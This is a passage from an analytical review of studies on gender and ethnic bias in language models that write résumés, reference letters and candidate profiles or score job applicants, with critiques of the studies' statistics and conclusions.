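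Another part of the experiment suggests that the gap is real regardless of what happened in that regression. The researchers generated more résumés without supplying a name, and asked GPT-4o mini to state each applicant's gender. In the 2,500 résumés they analysed, the men were 1.3 years older than the women in the same occupation and had graduated 1.2 years earlier. Peculiarities of the list of names can't explain this result, because no list was used. However, the comparison relies on occupations in which the model invented both men and women, and there would be few of those if the model gave most occupations a single gender, for example by making every chief executive a man.

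The list matters because Guilbeault and colleagues reused the 32 names that Armstrong and colleagues had taken from earlier research. The two experiments tested different models and both gave women less experience, but because they share names, they are not independent evidence about men's and women's names in general. For instance, if Gregory and Paul sound older than Katie and Cara, that could affect both results. Guilbeault and colleagues describe the men's and women's names as matched for perceived age, but Armstrong and colleagues do not mention age among their criteria. However, GPT-3.5 gave names within a group quite similar careers, with a standard deviation of about four months between names. If the same is true of GPT-4o mini, one or two odd names in this small set could not produce a gap of 1.6 years.

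Guilbeault and colleagues then had GPT-4o mini score the résumés it had written, from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and age helped men more than women. The analysis can be written as

score = a + b × age + c × male + d × (male × age)

where "male" is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, with further terms for occupation and name. The researchers estimated d at 0.04, so each additional decade of age added 0.4 points more to a man's score than to a woman's. Older men received the highest scores of all. Among the young, however, women scored higher than men, so c must be negative. The result is therefore not a general penalty for women. It favours older men over older women and younger women over younger men, and the researchers themselves warn that young men may be at a disadvantage.

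All these effects are small on a 100-point scale. In a simpler regression without the interaction, a year of age was worth 0.04 points, so a 1.6-year age gap would by itself change a score by less than a tenth of a point. The pattern held when the researchers changed the temperature.

The scores also cannot show how GPT-4o mini would treat a man and a woman with the same career. Stanford University's summary says that older men got the highest ratings even when their résumés were based on "the same initial information" as women's. The prompts were the same except for the name, but the finished résumés differed in dates, experience and possibly much else. An older man's résumé may have scored well because the model had written him a better career. To separate the effect of the name from that of the career, a researcher would have to swap the names on the finished résumés and score them again,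 much as Armstrong and colleagues did with real ones.

### A job and no name

Gender differences become far larger when the model is given a job and has to invent the person. For *Generating the Modal Worker* (October 2025), van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium for profiles of American workers in 41 occupations. The prompt named only the occupation, and each profile had to include a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and a short biography. They collected 10,000 profiles for each occupation from every model except DeepSeek V3.1, which supplied 1,000.

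For the typical occupation, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium each gave every profile the same gender. GPT-4 gave 99 percent of profiles the same gender, and Gemini 2.5 gave 89 percent. The researchers used each provider's default temperature, so the figures describe what an ordinary customer would get. Where that default is below 1, the figures exaggerate how one-sided the model's underlying probabilities are.

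In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the model reversed the actual gender majority among American workers in that job. In 20 of those 27, it invented mostly women for a job held mostly by men. All four models made most of their chefs women, and Gemini 2.5 made 85 percent of its software developers women. The researchers suspect that model developers have trained some models to avoid old stereotypes and overcorrected.

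Ethnicity was somewhat more varied. In a typical occupation, the most common ethnic group made up 97 percent of the profiles from DeepSeek V3.1, 86 percent from Mistral-medium, 79 percent from GPT-4 and 62 percent from Gemini 2.5. Although Gemini 2.5's profiles were the most varied by this measure, 99.9 percent of its housekeepers were Hispanic. Salary hardly depended on gender. In occupations where the models invented both men and women, three of the four usually gave them identical pay, and the typical difference with Gemini 2.5 was only $750. A model that very strongly associates gender with occupation therefore doesn't necessarily associate it with every other detail about a person.

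These were short profiles of people who already had the job. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender bias and propagation of stereotypes in GenAI-assisted recruitment*, came closer to recruitment by asking for the ideal candidate for a real vacancy. In August and September 2025, they used the ChatGPT website to give GPT-5 the full text of 114 job advertisements from LinkedIn in Italy, with three junior and three senior advertisements for each of 19 job titles. They told the model to act as a recruiter, state whether the ideal candidate was female or male, and describe the candidate in three adjectives.

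GPT-5 made 81 of the ideal candidates male and 33 female. All the candidates for human-resources jobs were women, and all those for operations, technical and manufacturing jobs were men. GPT-5 described the women more often as "communicative", "empathetic" or "creative", and the men more often as "reliable", "disciplined" or "decisive". ChatGPT also produced a portrait of each candidate, and 26 of the 33 women were smiling, compared with 22 of the 81 men.

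The overall split of 71 to 29 percent is weak evidence by itself because it depends on which jobs the researchers included. Two of the 19 titles, HR business partner and talent acquisition specialist, were in human resources, and they account for 12 of the 33 women. A list with more such jobs would have produced more women. The differences between types of job are better evidence, but the prompt gave GPT-5 no way to answer that gender did not matter, so they show which gender it picks when it has to pick one. The researchers also submitted each advertisement only once, so chance and the advertisement's wording may both have affected the choice. They point out that advertisements can contain gendered language, and that ChatGPT may adapt its answers to a user's earlier conversations.

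The same researchers also reversed the task, giving GPT-5 each person's gender and asking it to choose the job. They described 24 fictional Italian graduates under 35, half of them women, with matching ages, fields and levels of experience, and asked three times for each person's ideal job and three suitable adjectives. Women got five of the six human-resources jobs and men got six of the nine operations and technical jobs, but the jobs did not differ significantly by gender overall (p = 0.27). The adjectives did differ significantly (p = 0.002), although that p-value is probably too low because the test treated three answers about the same person as independent. GPT-5 used words about relationships and emotions 27 times for women and 11 times for men, and words about leadership and influence 13 times for women and 25 times for men.

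GPT-5 made every human-resources candidate a woman when it had to choose a gender, but when it had to choose a job for a woman, it did not always choose human resources. The choice of job also depends on a person's field and experience, and there are many jobs to choose from. The job task could also have missed a moderate difference, because its 72 answers were spread over several types of job. The near-total gender split in the first task is therefore good evidence that the model associates gender with occupation, but a poor guide to how strongly a stated gender would affect the advice it gives a particular woman.

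### What is known about newer models

OpenAI has since replaced both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, so a gap of 16 months or 1.6 years may not hold for current models. A search in December 2026 found no study that repeats either résumé experiment with an open prompt on a model released in 2026.

The closest test asked only for names. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, November 2026) had four models, MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B, generate names for people in various occupations in an Indian setting. For every model, women's names made up at most 0.24 percent of the orthopaedic surgeons but between 91 and almost 100 percent of the obstetricians and gynaecologists. Surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that Indian law protects because of historical discrimination, made up 8 to 11 percent of the names on average, well below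 those groups' share of the population.

These splits are as extreme as those van der Linden and colleagues found a year earlier, although the occupations and the country differ. Some newer models evidently still give an occupation a single gender. But a list of surgeons' names contains no dates, degrees or previous jobs, so we can't tell from it whether any of these models would still write a woman a shorter career than a man in the same occupation.

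## Does the wording change when the qualifications are fixed?

A model can invent different facts for men and women, such as giving a woman a shorter career than a man. A prompt that fixes the applicants' qualifications prevents most of this, so any remaining difference must come from how the model presents the facts or from claims it adds. For example, if two applicants have both managed a team of six for four years, the model could slant the presentation by writing that one "led" the team and the other "supported" it, or it could add a claim by giving one of them an award that wasn't in the prompt.

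Fixing the qualifications is a stricter test than an open prompt because the model can no longer give men and women different occupations, a difference that made GPT-3.5's résumés hard to interpret. It is also closer to ordinary use, since people who want help with an application usually give the model their own details. But researchers have supplied anything from a complete résumé to a few facts, and the model still has to invent whatever they leave out.

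### German résumés and the word "Fachkraft"

In a study published in September 2026, Leininger and colleagues drew 30 random profiles from the records of Chemistree, a German job-matching company. Each profile contained a real person's answers to 23 questions about skills, education, languages, working style and preferences. The profiles didn't include employers, schools or dates, so the models had to invent them.

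The researchers combined every profile with 40 names, ten each for German men, German women, Turkish men and Turkish women. Each man shared a surname with a woman, as with Daniel and Daniela Kuhn. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and three sizes of the open model Qwen3 each wrote 1,200 résumés from these combinations. The researchers then deleted the names and personal details, replaced gendered job titles with shared forms and reduced the remaining words to their dictionary forms. They trained leakage classifiers to guess the applicant's group from the resulting text.

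| Model | Gender, accuracy | Gender, AUC | German or Turkish name, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.825 | 0.900 | 0.499 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.540 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.636 | 0.683 | 0.499 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.670 | 0.754 | 0.503 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.687 | 0.686 | 0.579 |

The Qwen3 figures come from runs in which the model could choose only among the 20 most likely tokens at each step. When the researchers raised that limit to 64, the AUC for gender fell slightly at every size, to between 0.652 and 0.704.

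To reach an AUC of 0.9, the classifiers needed on average only about five words for GPT-4o mini and seven for Gemini. With so few words they could hardly have memorised 40 separate names, so the pattern probably holds for most of the names.

The most important word was "Fachkraft", which means a specialist or skilled worker of either gender. For GPT-4o mini, Gemini and Qwen3-8B, the classifier selected it in all 30 repeats as a sign of a woman's name. The signs of a man's name varied by model: "Fach-mann/-frau" for GPT-4o mini, "Profi" (a professional) for Gemini, and "Sport" and "ergebnisorientiert" (results-oriented) for Qwen3-8B.

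A simple calculation shows how uneven the use of such a word has to be. If the only clue were whether a word appears, and it appeared in a share p of women's résumés and a share q of men's, then

AUC = 0.5 + (p − q) / 2

A classifier that checked only whether a résumé contained "Fachkraft" would need a gap of 80 percentage points to reach an AUC of 0.9, such as the word appearing in 90 percent of women's résumés and 10 percent of men's. The real classifiers also used other words and counted how often each occurred, so the actual gap for "Fachkraft" may be smaller.

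### Did the neutralisation leave a trace of gender?

Leininger and colleagues replaced both "Fachmann" (a male specialist) and "Fachfrau" (a female specialist) in GPT-4o mini's output with the label "Fach-mann/-frau". They left "Fachkraft" unchanged because it is already neutral. Readers can therefore tell whether the model used a gendered or a neutral form, but not whether a gendered form was male or female.

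That choice can reveal gender by itself. Suppose a model describes 80 of 100 men as "Fachmann" and the other 20 as "Fachkraft", while it describes 80 of 100 women as "Fachkraft" and the other 20 as "Fachfrau". If a shared label then replaces "Fachmann" and "Fachfrau", it appears in 80 men's résumés and 20 women's. A classifier that used only this label would identify gender correctly 80 percent of the time, although no openly male or female word remains. If the label had also replaced "Fachkraft", it would appear in all 200 résumés and would no longer reveal gender.

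The researchers conclude that the leakage comes from subtle choices between words with the same meaning, not from openly gendered wording. This is true of the cleaned texts, but grammar may well be the source of those choices. Calling a woman a "Fachmann" is awkward in German, and "Fachkraft" is a standard alternative. *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (2025) includes instructions for German that recommend endings such as "-kraft" in place of masculine and feminine forms. If a model follows this convention more often for women, that need not reflect any judgment of their ability.

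The substitution rule cannot explain all of the leakage. The word "Profi" distinguished Gemini's résumés for men, and the rule did not create it. But the classifier gave it far less weight than "Fachkraft". To find out how much leakage depends on this group of words, the researchers would have to merge them all and train the classifiers again. Whatever the cause, a classifier could still recover gender from résumés that an employer cleaned with the same rule.

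Qwen3-8B's "ergebnisorientiert" fits the stereotype of the assertive man, but it is one word in one model, and the résumés showed little sign of a broader stereotype. When the researchers counted words from established German lists of agentic and communal language, they found no consistent gap between men and women across the models. The length of the résumés did not differ noticeably by gender either.

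The null result for Turkish names rules out an ethnic difference as easy to detect as the gender difference, but not a small one. The researchers chose the simplest classifier that performed nearly as well as the best one, and this method tends to discard weak signals. For GPT-4o mini, the classifier kept fewer than two words on average, and its AUC stayed close to 0.5 in every repeat. The word it picked most often was "Muttersprache" (mother tongue), mainly in phrases stating that the applicant was a native speaker of Turkish. German and Turkish names had the same profiles, so GPT-4o mini seems to have occasionally added this fact because of the name.

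Recommendation letters written by people also contain gender cues after names and pronouns are removed. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) reports that classifiers guessed the applicant's gender with up to 68 percent accuracy from such letters to an American medical residency programme. However, those applicants may have had different strengths, whereas the German résumés describe the same 30 people under every name.

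### Reference letters with and without a biography

Wan and colleagues tried both kinds of prompt in an earlier experiment, in 2023. For one, they had ChatGPT write 120 reference letters from little more than a name, gender, age and occupation. They compared nine groups of words using odds ratios, where a figure above 1 means the words were more common in men's letters. The ratio was 1.18 for agentic words, 1.07 for leadership words, 1.00 for professional words, 0.91 for communal words and 0.84 for words about personal life. The paper gives no margins of error for these ratios, and 120 letters is a small sample.

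A larger experiment with open prompts found a less consistent pattern. Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues (*What's in a Name?*, 2024) collected 1,400 letters from GPT-3.5, the main batch in May and June 2023. Each prompt gave only a name, from a set of 200, and a purpose, such as a research position or an award for a kind colleague. Letters for women contained more references to other people in five of six prompts. Agentic and achievement-related language was more common for men in some prompts and for women in others.

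To keep the qualifications fixed, Wan and colleagues took biographies from Wikipedia and changed the names and gendered words, so that the same career could belong to a man or a woman. They analysed 6,028 letters by ChatGPT and 4,228 by Alpaca, a small open model from Stanford University. Software labelled each sentence as agentic or communal, positive or negative, and formal or informal.

ChatGPT's letters for men had a higher share of agentic sentences (t = 10.47) and positive sentences (t = 5.93) than its letters for women. The difference in formality was not significant at the usual 5 percent level (p = 0.07), but the paper counts it as significant because it uses a 10 percent threshold. Assuming half the letters were for each gender, the gaps are only about 0.27 standard deviations for agency, 0.15 for positivity and 0.04 for formality. With a gap of 0.27, a randomly chosen letter for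 a man would be more agentic than one for a woman about 58 percent of the time. Alpaca's agency gap was almost the same, at 0.26.

Supplying a biography therefore did not remove the difference. The experiment can't show whether the biography reduced it, because the researchers counted words in the open letters but classified sentences in the letters based on a biography.

### Do the invented claims make the bias worse?

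Wan and colleagues also looked at what the models added to the biographies. They used a program to check whether each sentence in a letter followed from the biography, and counted any that did not as invented. This broad definition covers false achievements, but also ordinary praise such as calling someone a joy to work with, which no biography would support.

They then compared the invented sentences with the whole letters and concluded that invention amplifies gender bias. The statistics do not support that conclusion. They tested only whether invented text was less formal, positive or agentic than the full letter for women, and only whether it was more so for men. In a one-sided test like this, a p-value near 1 means the difference runs strongly the other way.

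| Model and measure | Women: p-value for "invented text is lower" | Men: p-value for "invented text is higher" | Invented text compared with the full letter, both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, formality | 1.00 | below 0.001 | More formal |
| ChatGPT, positivity | 1.00 | below 0.001 | More positive |
| ChatGPT, agency | below 0.001 | 1.00 | Less agentic |
| Alpaca, formality | below 0.001 | 1.00 | Less formal |
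| Alpaca, positivity | 0.99 | below 0.001 | More positive |
| Alpaca, agency | below 0.001 | 1.00 | Less agentic |

In every row, the invented sentences differ from the full letters in the same direction for men and women. ChatGPT's invented sentences, for example, were less agentic for both. Amplification would mean a larger gap between men and women in the invented sentences than in the full letters. The full letters do show a gender difference, but these tests do not compare the two gaps, so the claim that invention makes the difference worse remains unproven.

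### A newer test of reference letters

In *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with GPT-5 in October 2025. They wrote 30 descriptions of an applicant for orthopaedic surgery training and the applicant's relationship with the letter writer. They gave ChatGPT each description twice, once about Hannah and once about Eric.

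Agentic words made up 2.15 percent of Eric's letters and 2.11 percent of Hannah's, and communal words made up 0.88 and 0.86 percent. Neither difference was close to significant. Hannah's letters contained more personal pronouns, more auxiliary verbs such as "can", and more words about communication, but none of these three differences remains significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The researchers tested 30 categories besides the openly gendered words, so one or two would probably differ significantly by chance.

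The researchers ran the descriptions again with the name Alex, changing only the pronouns. All three differences disappeared, and a new one appeared in words about helping others, which made up 3.27 percent of the women's letters and 2.79 percent of the men's. This difference was also not significant after the correction. The paper concludes that ChatGPT's letters contain systematic gender differences, but differences that do not recur in the second run are poor evidence for that.

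The experiment does not prove that GPT-5 treats men and women alike. With 30 pairs, it could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.53 standard deviations or more, and the agency gap in ChatGPT's letters from 2023 was roughly half that. It also used only one distinctively male and one distinctively female name.

### Interview answers and adjectives

Other experiments fix the task but supply few facts or none. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Bias in LLM-generated Interview Responses*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet answer five common interview questions, such as "Tell me about yourself", on behalf of an applicant. They used 70 popular American names and 60 jobs, half held mostly by men and half mostly by women. The prompt gave the name, the job, the question and a pronoun, but no qualifications. This made it an open prompt with a fixed job, and the models had to make up the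 experience they described.

The researchers used software to measure 51 features of the answers. Men's answers were longer and contained more language about achievement and risk. Women's contained more pronouns, emotion and references to other people. These differences mostly ran in the same direction across the three models and five questions. One reason may be that the questions drew similar answers. The researchers read a sample of answers about the applicant's weaknesses and found that almost 98 percent emphasised strengths.

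Depending on the model, women scored higher on average on 64 to 70 percent of the features that differed significantly, but the differences were proportionally larger on the features where men scored higher. Answers for jobs held mostly by men tended to show more differences. These counts don't measure the size of the differences. The consistency across models is better evidence that the name and pronoun affected the style, though some of the effect may come from the models inventing different careers.

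The experiment in which GPT-5 suggested jobs and adjectives for 24 matched graduates falls somewhere in between. Its prompt, described in *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026), stated the person's gender and five other facts. Of those five, only age, level of experience and field (one of three broad ones) varied. The suggested jobs and industries did not differ significantly between men and women (p = 0.38 for industries), but the adjectives did.

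GPT-5 produced 108 adjectives for the women and 108 for the men. It used more relational words for women and more leadership words for men. It also used words about practicality and reliability, such as "determined" and "responsible", more often for men (37 times) than for women (21).

These gaps are large, but the profiles didn't describe anyone's personality, so GPT-5 had to invent the adjectives, and gender was one of the few facts it could use. One researcher also had to use judgement to sort the adjectives into categories, which the others then checked. "Determined", for instance, counted as practical, though it might equally suggest leadership. The experiment is good evidence that stating a gender changes how GPT-5 describes someone when it has no information about their personality, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 would describe a man and a woman differently if it had real evidence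 about their character.

### Summaries of complete résumés

A model has the least to invent when it summarises a finished résumé. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six models on this task, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. They used 100 first names for each combination of race (Black or White) and gender (male or female), all with the surname Williams. They compared the summaries on reading ease, reading time, positive tone, subjectivity and how favourably the text described the person.

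Changing the applicant's gender made almost no difference for any of the six models. Changing race produced significant differences more often, in about 17 percent of comparisons for the worst model, Mixtral 8x7B, and in none for Command-R. These percentages don't measure how large the differences were. The researchers also added extracurricular activities that reflected the applicant's background, which strengthened the cue but made some résumés differ in more than the name.

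*Bias in the Tails*, published in April 2026, examined nearly a million résumé summaries by GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers built 1,073 résumés from official American descriptions of job tasks and matched them with real vacancies. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth on how well the applicant suited the job. The models had to call every applicant "they" and avoid mentioning qualifications the résumé didn't support.

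On average, the names hardly affected the wording. The largest gap in positive tone between any two groups was about 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The mix of analytical, managerial, technical and social tasks in the factual sentences shifted by less than two percentage points.

The researchers also looked for rare but large changes in the fourth sentence, using a classifier that scored how agentic it was from 0 to 1. For each model, they set a limit that only 5 percent of the differences between repeats under the same name exceeded, then counted how often differences between summaries under different names exceeded it. For GPT-4o mini, this happened only slightly more than 5 percent of the time. For the three open models, some groups exceeded the limit 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as the repeats did. In one example, Llama wrote that a prospective chief executive with an Asian woman's name had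 "the ability to direct staff". With a Black man's name, the same applicant had experience of "staff management". The agency scores were 0.08 and 0.90, although many readers would barely notice the difference in wording.

These large changes did not consistently favour any group. They also tended to affect résumés whose summaries were already unstable. Between 72 and 88 percent of the cases with a large change between names also had one when the model repeated the task under the same name.

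The comparison with repeats may also exaggerate the effect of ethnicity and gender. The models ran at temperature 0, and in 77 percent of Gemma's repeats the agency score did not change. Any edit to the prompt, even swapping one White woman's name for another, might change the wording more than a repeat does. The researchers found that large changes were more common between ethnic groups than between men and women of the same group, and took this as a sign that the demographic contrast mattered. But each ethnic group had only one surname, so changing the ethnicity replaced the whole name, while changing the gender replaced only the first name.

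### When another model reads the summaries

*Bias in the Tails* tested whether these variations could affect a score by having GPT-4o mini and Gemma rate each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10. The models saw the original résumé, the whole summary or only its fourth sentence. The figures below are for Gemma's summaries. The spread is the average difference between an applicant's highest and lowest scores under the eight names. The last column shows how often two of those names would lead to different decisions if the passing score were 6.

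| Judge | What it read | Spread in points | Pairs of names with different decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Original résumé | 0.53 | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | Fourth sentence only | 0.74 | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | Whole summary | 0.47 | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Original résumé | 0.35 | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Fourth sentence only | 0.71 | 10.2% |
| Gemma | Whole summary | 0.42 | 4.4% |

If k of the eight names pass, the share of pairs with different decisions is k(8 − k)/28. For example, if seven names pass and one fails, the decisions differ in a quarter of the pairs.

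The scores varied most when the judges read only the evaluative sentence, and much less when they also had the facts. With the original résumé, group differences were small but consistent, with Black and Hispanic women tending to score highest and White men lowest. With the evaluative sentence alone, group differences were negligible. An audit that compared only group averages would therefore miss that the same applicant could pass under one name and fail under another. However, the table does not show how often two summaries under the *same* name would lead to different decisions. Given how unstable some summaries were, names may account for only part of these reversals.

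### Comparing fixed facts with open prompts

Three of the experiments used GPT-4o mini, so they can be roughly compared. When Guilbeault and colleagues gave the model a name and an occupation, it made women 1.6 years younger than men and gave them almost a year less experience. With the partly fixed German profiles, the clearest difference was which word for "specialist" it chose. When it summarised complete English résumés, average differences almost disappeared, and its evaluative sentences varied about as much as they did across repeated runs. The differences became less consequential as the prompt left the model less to invent. But the language and the task also changed, and the English summaries had to use "they", so the supplied facts may not be the only reason.

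When the facts are fixed, the evidence of differences is mainly about wording, such as the higher share of agentic sentences in ChatGPT's letters for men in 2023. Open prompts produced differences in dates, job levels and languages, which an employer could use to rank applicants. Claims that the models add to the fixed facts are harder to assess. The German models had to invent employers and dates, but Leininger and colleagues looked for predictive words and did not compare the length of the invented careers. Those résumés could therefore differ in experience without the results showing it.

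The amount of detail in the prompt also seems to matter within a single model. GPT-5 used clearly different adjectives for men and women when the prompt included almost no information about them. Its reference letters, based on fuller descriptions, showed no detectable gap in agentic or communal language, though that test was too small to rule out a modest one. A direct test would give the same model the same names in an open prompt, with a short profile, and with a complete résumé, and measure all the texts the same way. Wan and colleagues came closest to this in 2023, but they measured their two sets of letters differently, and the version of ChatGPT they tested is long out of date.

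## Do scoring tests find the same biases as generated text?

For gender, many scoring tests find the opposite bias from the one in generated text. GPT-4o mini invented almost a year less experience for women than for men, but it tends to choose the woman's CV when it has to pick between two equivalent ones. In 2024, Armstrong and colleagues concluded from GPT-3.5's résumés that generated text can reveal biases that scores conceal. If that were generally true, scoring tests would find no bias or a weaker one, rather than a reversed one.

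### Seven scoring experiments

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew each applicant's education, work history and skills at random and added a name, so the groups were equally qualified on average. Compared with White men, White women scored 0.22 points higher and Black women 0.38 points higher, while Black men scored 0.30 points lower. An audit that looked only at race would have found a gap of 0.07 points, because Black women's higher scores nearly offset Black men's lower ones. The team later tested four more models and reported in *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025) that all five models favoured women and most scored Black men below White men.

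Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. Each model chose the better candidate, then chose again with the names swapped. Across 70 occupations, the models picked the woman 56.9 percent of the time, and the preference was significant in every model. Since each CV appeared under both names, switching from a man's name to a woman's raised a CV's chance of being chosen from 43.1 to 56.9 percent. The order of the CVs mattered about twice as much, and the models chose the first one 63.5 percent of the time.

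In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) used 332,044 real job advertisements from India but no CVs. For each advertisement, they asked six small open models whether to interview "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", two equally qualified candidates. Most of the models favoured men. Ministral chose the woman for 1.4 percent of the advertisements, Llama 3.1 for 41 percent and Gemma 2 for 87.3 percent.

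In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo called men back 1.92 percentage points more often than women. Of the twelve later models with gender results, ten significantly favoured women and two showed no significant gap.

Two further experiments tested for bias outside the English-speaking world. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, converted 60 real résumés into the standard Japanese format and had five models score them in Japanese under 12 male and 12 female names. Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026), in *Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation*, had GPT-4o score 2,350 Mexican CVs for each of six occupations, then score them again after switching the first name and stated gender.

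*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, November 2026) tested the newest models. It compared two ordinary language models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, with two decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any text. All four assessed 572 CVs against the same seven criteria, and a formula turned their answers into a score from 0 to 100.

In the table, a plus sign means an advantage for women or for Black candidates.

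| Experiment | Models | Task | Women compared with men | Black compared with White candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-3.5 | Score from 0 to 100 | +0.45 points | −0.30 points for men, +0.16 for women |
| Rozado, 2026 | 22 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1 | Choose one of two CVs | Chosen 56.9% of the time | Not tested |
| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, May 2025 | Six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | Choose "Mr. X" or "Ms. X" | Chosen 1.4% to 87.3% of the time | Not tested |
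| Gao and colleagues, June 2026 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Callback, yes or no | −1.92 percentage points | −2.12 percentage points |
| Gao and colleagues, June 2026 | Models released from 2024 to April 2026 | Callback, yes or no | No significant gap, or up to +5.80 percentage points | No significant gap, or up to +3.01 percentage points |
| Hoffstedde and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B | Score from 1 to 10 | +0.16 points | Not tested |
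| Cruz and colleagues, May 2026 | GPT-4o, August 2024 version | Score from 1 to 10 | +0.08 to +0.27 points in five occupations, −0.04 for truck drivers | Not tested |
| Ul Haq and colleagues, November 2026 | GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol | Score from 0 to 100 | +0.23 and +0.26 points, neither significant | −0.02 and +0.03 points, neither significant |
| Ul Haq and colleagues, November 2026 | JEV, a decision model | Score from 0 to 100 | +0.16 points | +0.24 points |

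The last two rows use names as the cue. The results for GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol are weak evidence of fairness because these models give different scores when they read the same CV twice. GPT-6 Luna's scores for an unchanged CV had a standard deviation of 4.11 points. With 572 pairs of scores, this variation alone gives a standard error of about √2 × 4.11 / √572 = 0.24 points, so the experiment could easily miss a gap as large as the 0.45 points in GPT-3.5's scores. JEV's scores barely varied between runs, which is why its smaller gaps are statistically significant.

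The Mexican figures also need some explanation. Cruz and colleagues scored all the original CVs first and the switched versions afterwards, in newly shuffled groups of ten. If g is the advantage of being a woman and s is any general shift in scores between the two rounds, then

change when a woman's CV becomes a man's = s − g

change when a man's CV becomes a woman's = s + g

For truck drivers, women's CVs gained 0.151 points from the switch, which the paper presents as a reward for being male. But men's CVs also gained 0.066 points from the opposite switch. Solving the two equations gives a general shift of about 0.11 points and a disadvantage for women of 0.04, which could be due to chance, judging by the published confidence intervals. The table gives g for every occupation, and the other five values are clearly positive.

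### Where the scoring tests disagree

The results conflict most for GPT-3.5, which several audits tested. Two of them can be put on the same scale by considering an employer who advances every applicant scoring at least 80. An and colleagues estimate that, under this rule, GPT-3.5 would advance White women 1.4 percentage points more often than White men and Black women 3.1 points more often than Black men, an average advantage for women of about 2.2 points. Gao and colleagues found an advantage of 1.9 points for men. Armstrong and colleagues found almost no difference by gender, and Veldanda and colleagues detected none.

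OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, so some of these researchers may have tested different ones. That cannot be the whole explanation, since *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two résumé audits of the same June 2023 version that also disagreed. One found extensive gender and racial bias, while the other found neither but found discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation. The audits differ in their names, jobs, résumés and questions. When effects are only one or two percentage points, any of these differences could reverse their direction.

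The tests agree better once a general preference for one gender is separated from occupational stereotypes. A simple way to write this is

advantage for a woman in an occupation = a + b × (share of women in that occupation)

Here a is the general preference, and b shows whether women do better in occupations that already employ many women. In Rozado's experiment, women had an overall advantage, which was larger in occupations with more women (a correlation of 0.48). In the Mexican experiment, the advantage was 0.27 points for primary teachers and 0.25 for nurses, but only 0.09 for chief financial officers and 0.08 for software developers.

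Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found the same kind of stereotyping in models with opposite general preferences. To remove those preferences, they adjusted each model's decision threshold so that it picked women for exactly half of the advertisements. They then measured how differently the two halves were spread across occupations:

segregation = ½ × Σ |share of women's jobs in an occupation − share of men's jobs in it|

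The result is 0 when men and women receive the same mix of occupations and 1 when they share none. It ranged from 0.21 for Granite and Qwen to 0.38 for Gemma, the model that had favoured women most. Most models also assigned women lower-paid jobs. The difference in pay was about 9 percent for Llama 3.1 and 57 percent for Ministral, although Llama 3 assigned women jobs that paid about 16 percent more.

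A general preference can also be easy to change. Llama 3.1 chose women for 11 percent of the advertisements when instructed to take on a disagreeable personality, and for more than 95 percent when given a personality high in openness to experience.

Occupational stereotypes therefore appear in scoring tests as well as in generated text. GPT-5 made every ideal candidate for a human-resources job a woman, and scoring tests of other models show a weaker form of the same association. The Japanese results are an exception, because the advantage for women was largest for secretaries but smallest for nurses, and slightly larger in finance than in health care. An and colleagues also found that women scored higher than men both in jobs with many women and in jobs with few.

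### How a model can write women shorter careers and still prefer them

Scoring and writing disagree more clearly about experience. GPT-4o mini is the best example: besides writing shorter careers for women in the experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues, it was one of Rozado's 22 models, all of which preferred women. The two tests used different names and occupations, but they measured different things anyway:

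writing: P(résumé | name, occupation)

scoring: P(callback | résumé, name, occupation)

The first expression is the chance that the model writes a particular résumé for an applicant. The second is the chance that it calls back an applicant who already has that résumé. One can favour men while the other favours women. A human recruiter could expect female engineers to have less experience on average, yet favour a woman over a man with the same experience.

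Those two tendencies might be connected. If a model expects women to have weaker files, a file of normal strength could look more impressive under a woman's name. But women should then gain most in occupations where the model expects least of them. If those are the jobs held mostly by men, the evidence from Rozado and from Mexico counts against this explanation, because women gained most in jobs held mostly by women.

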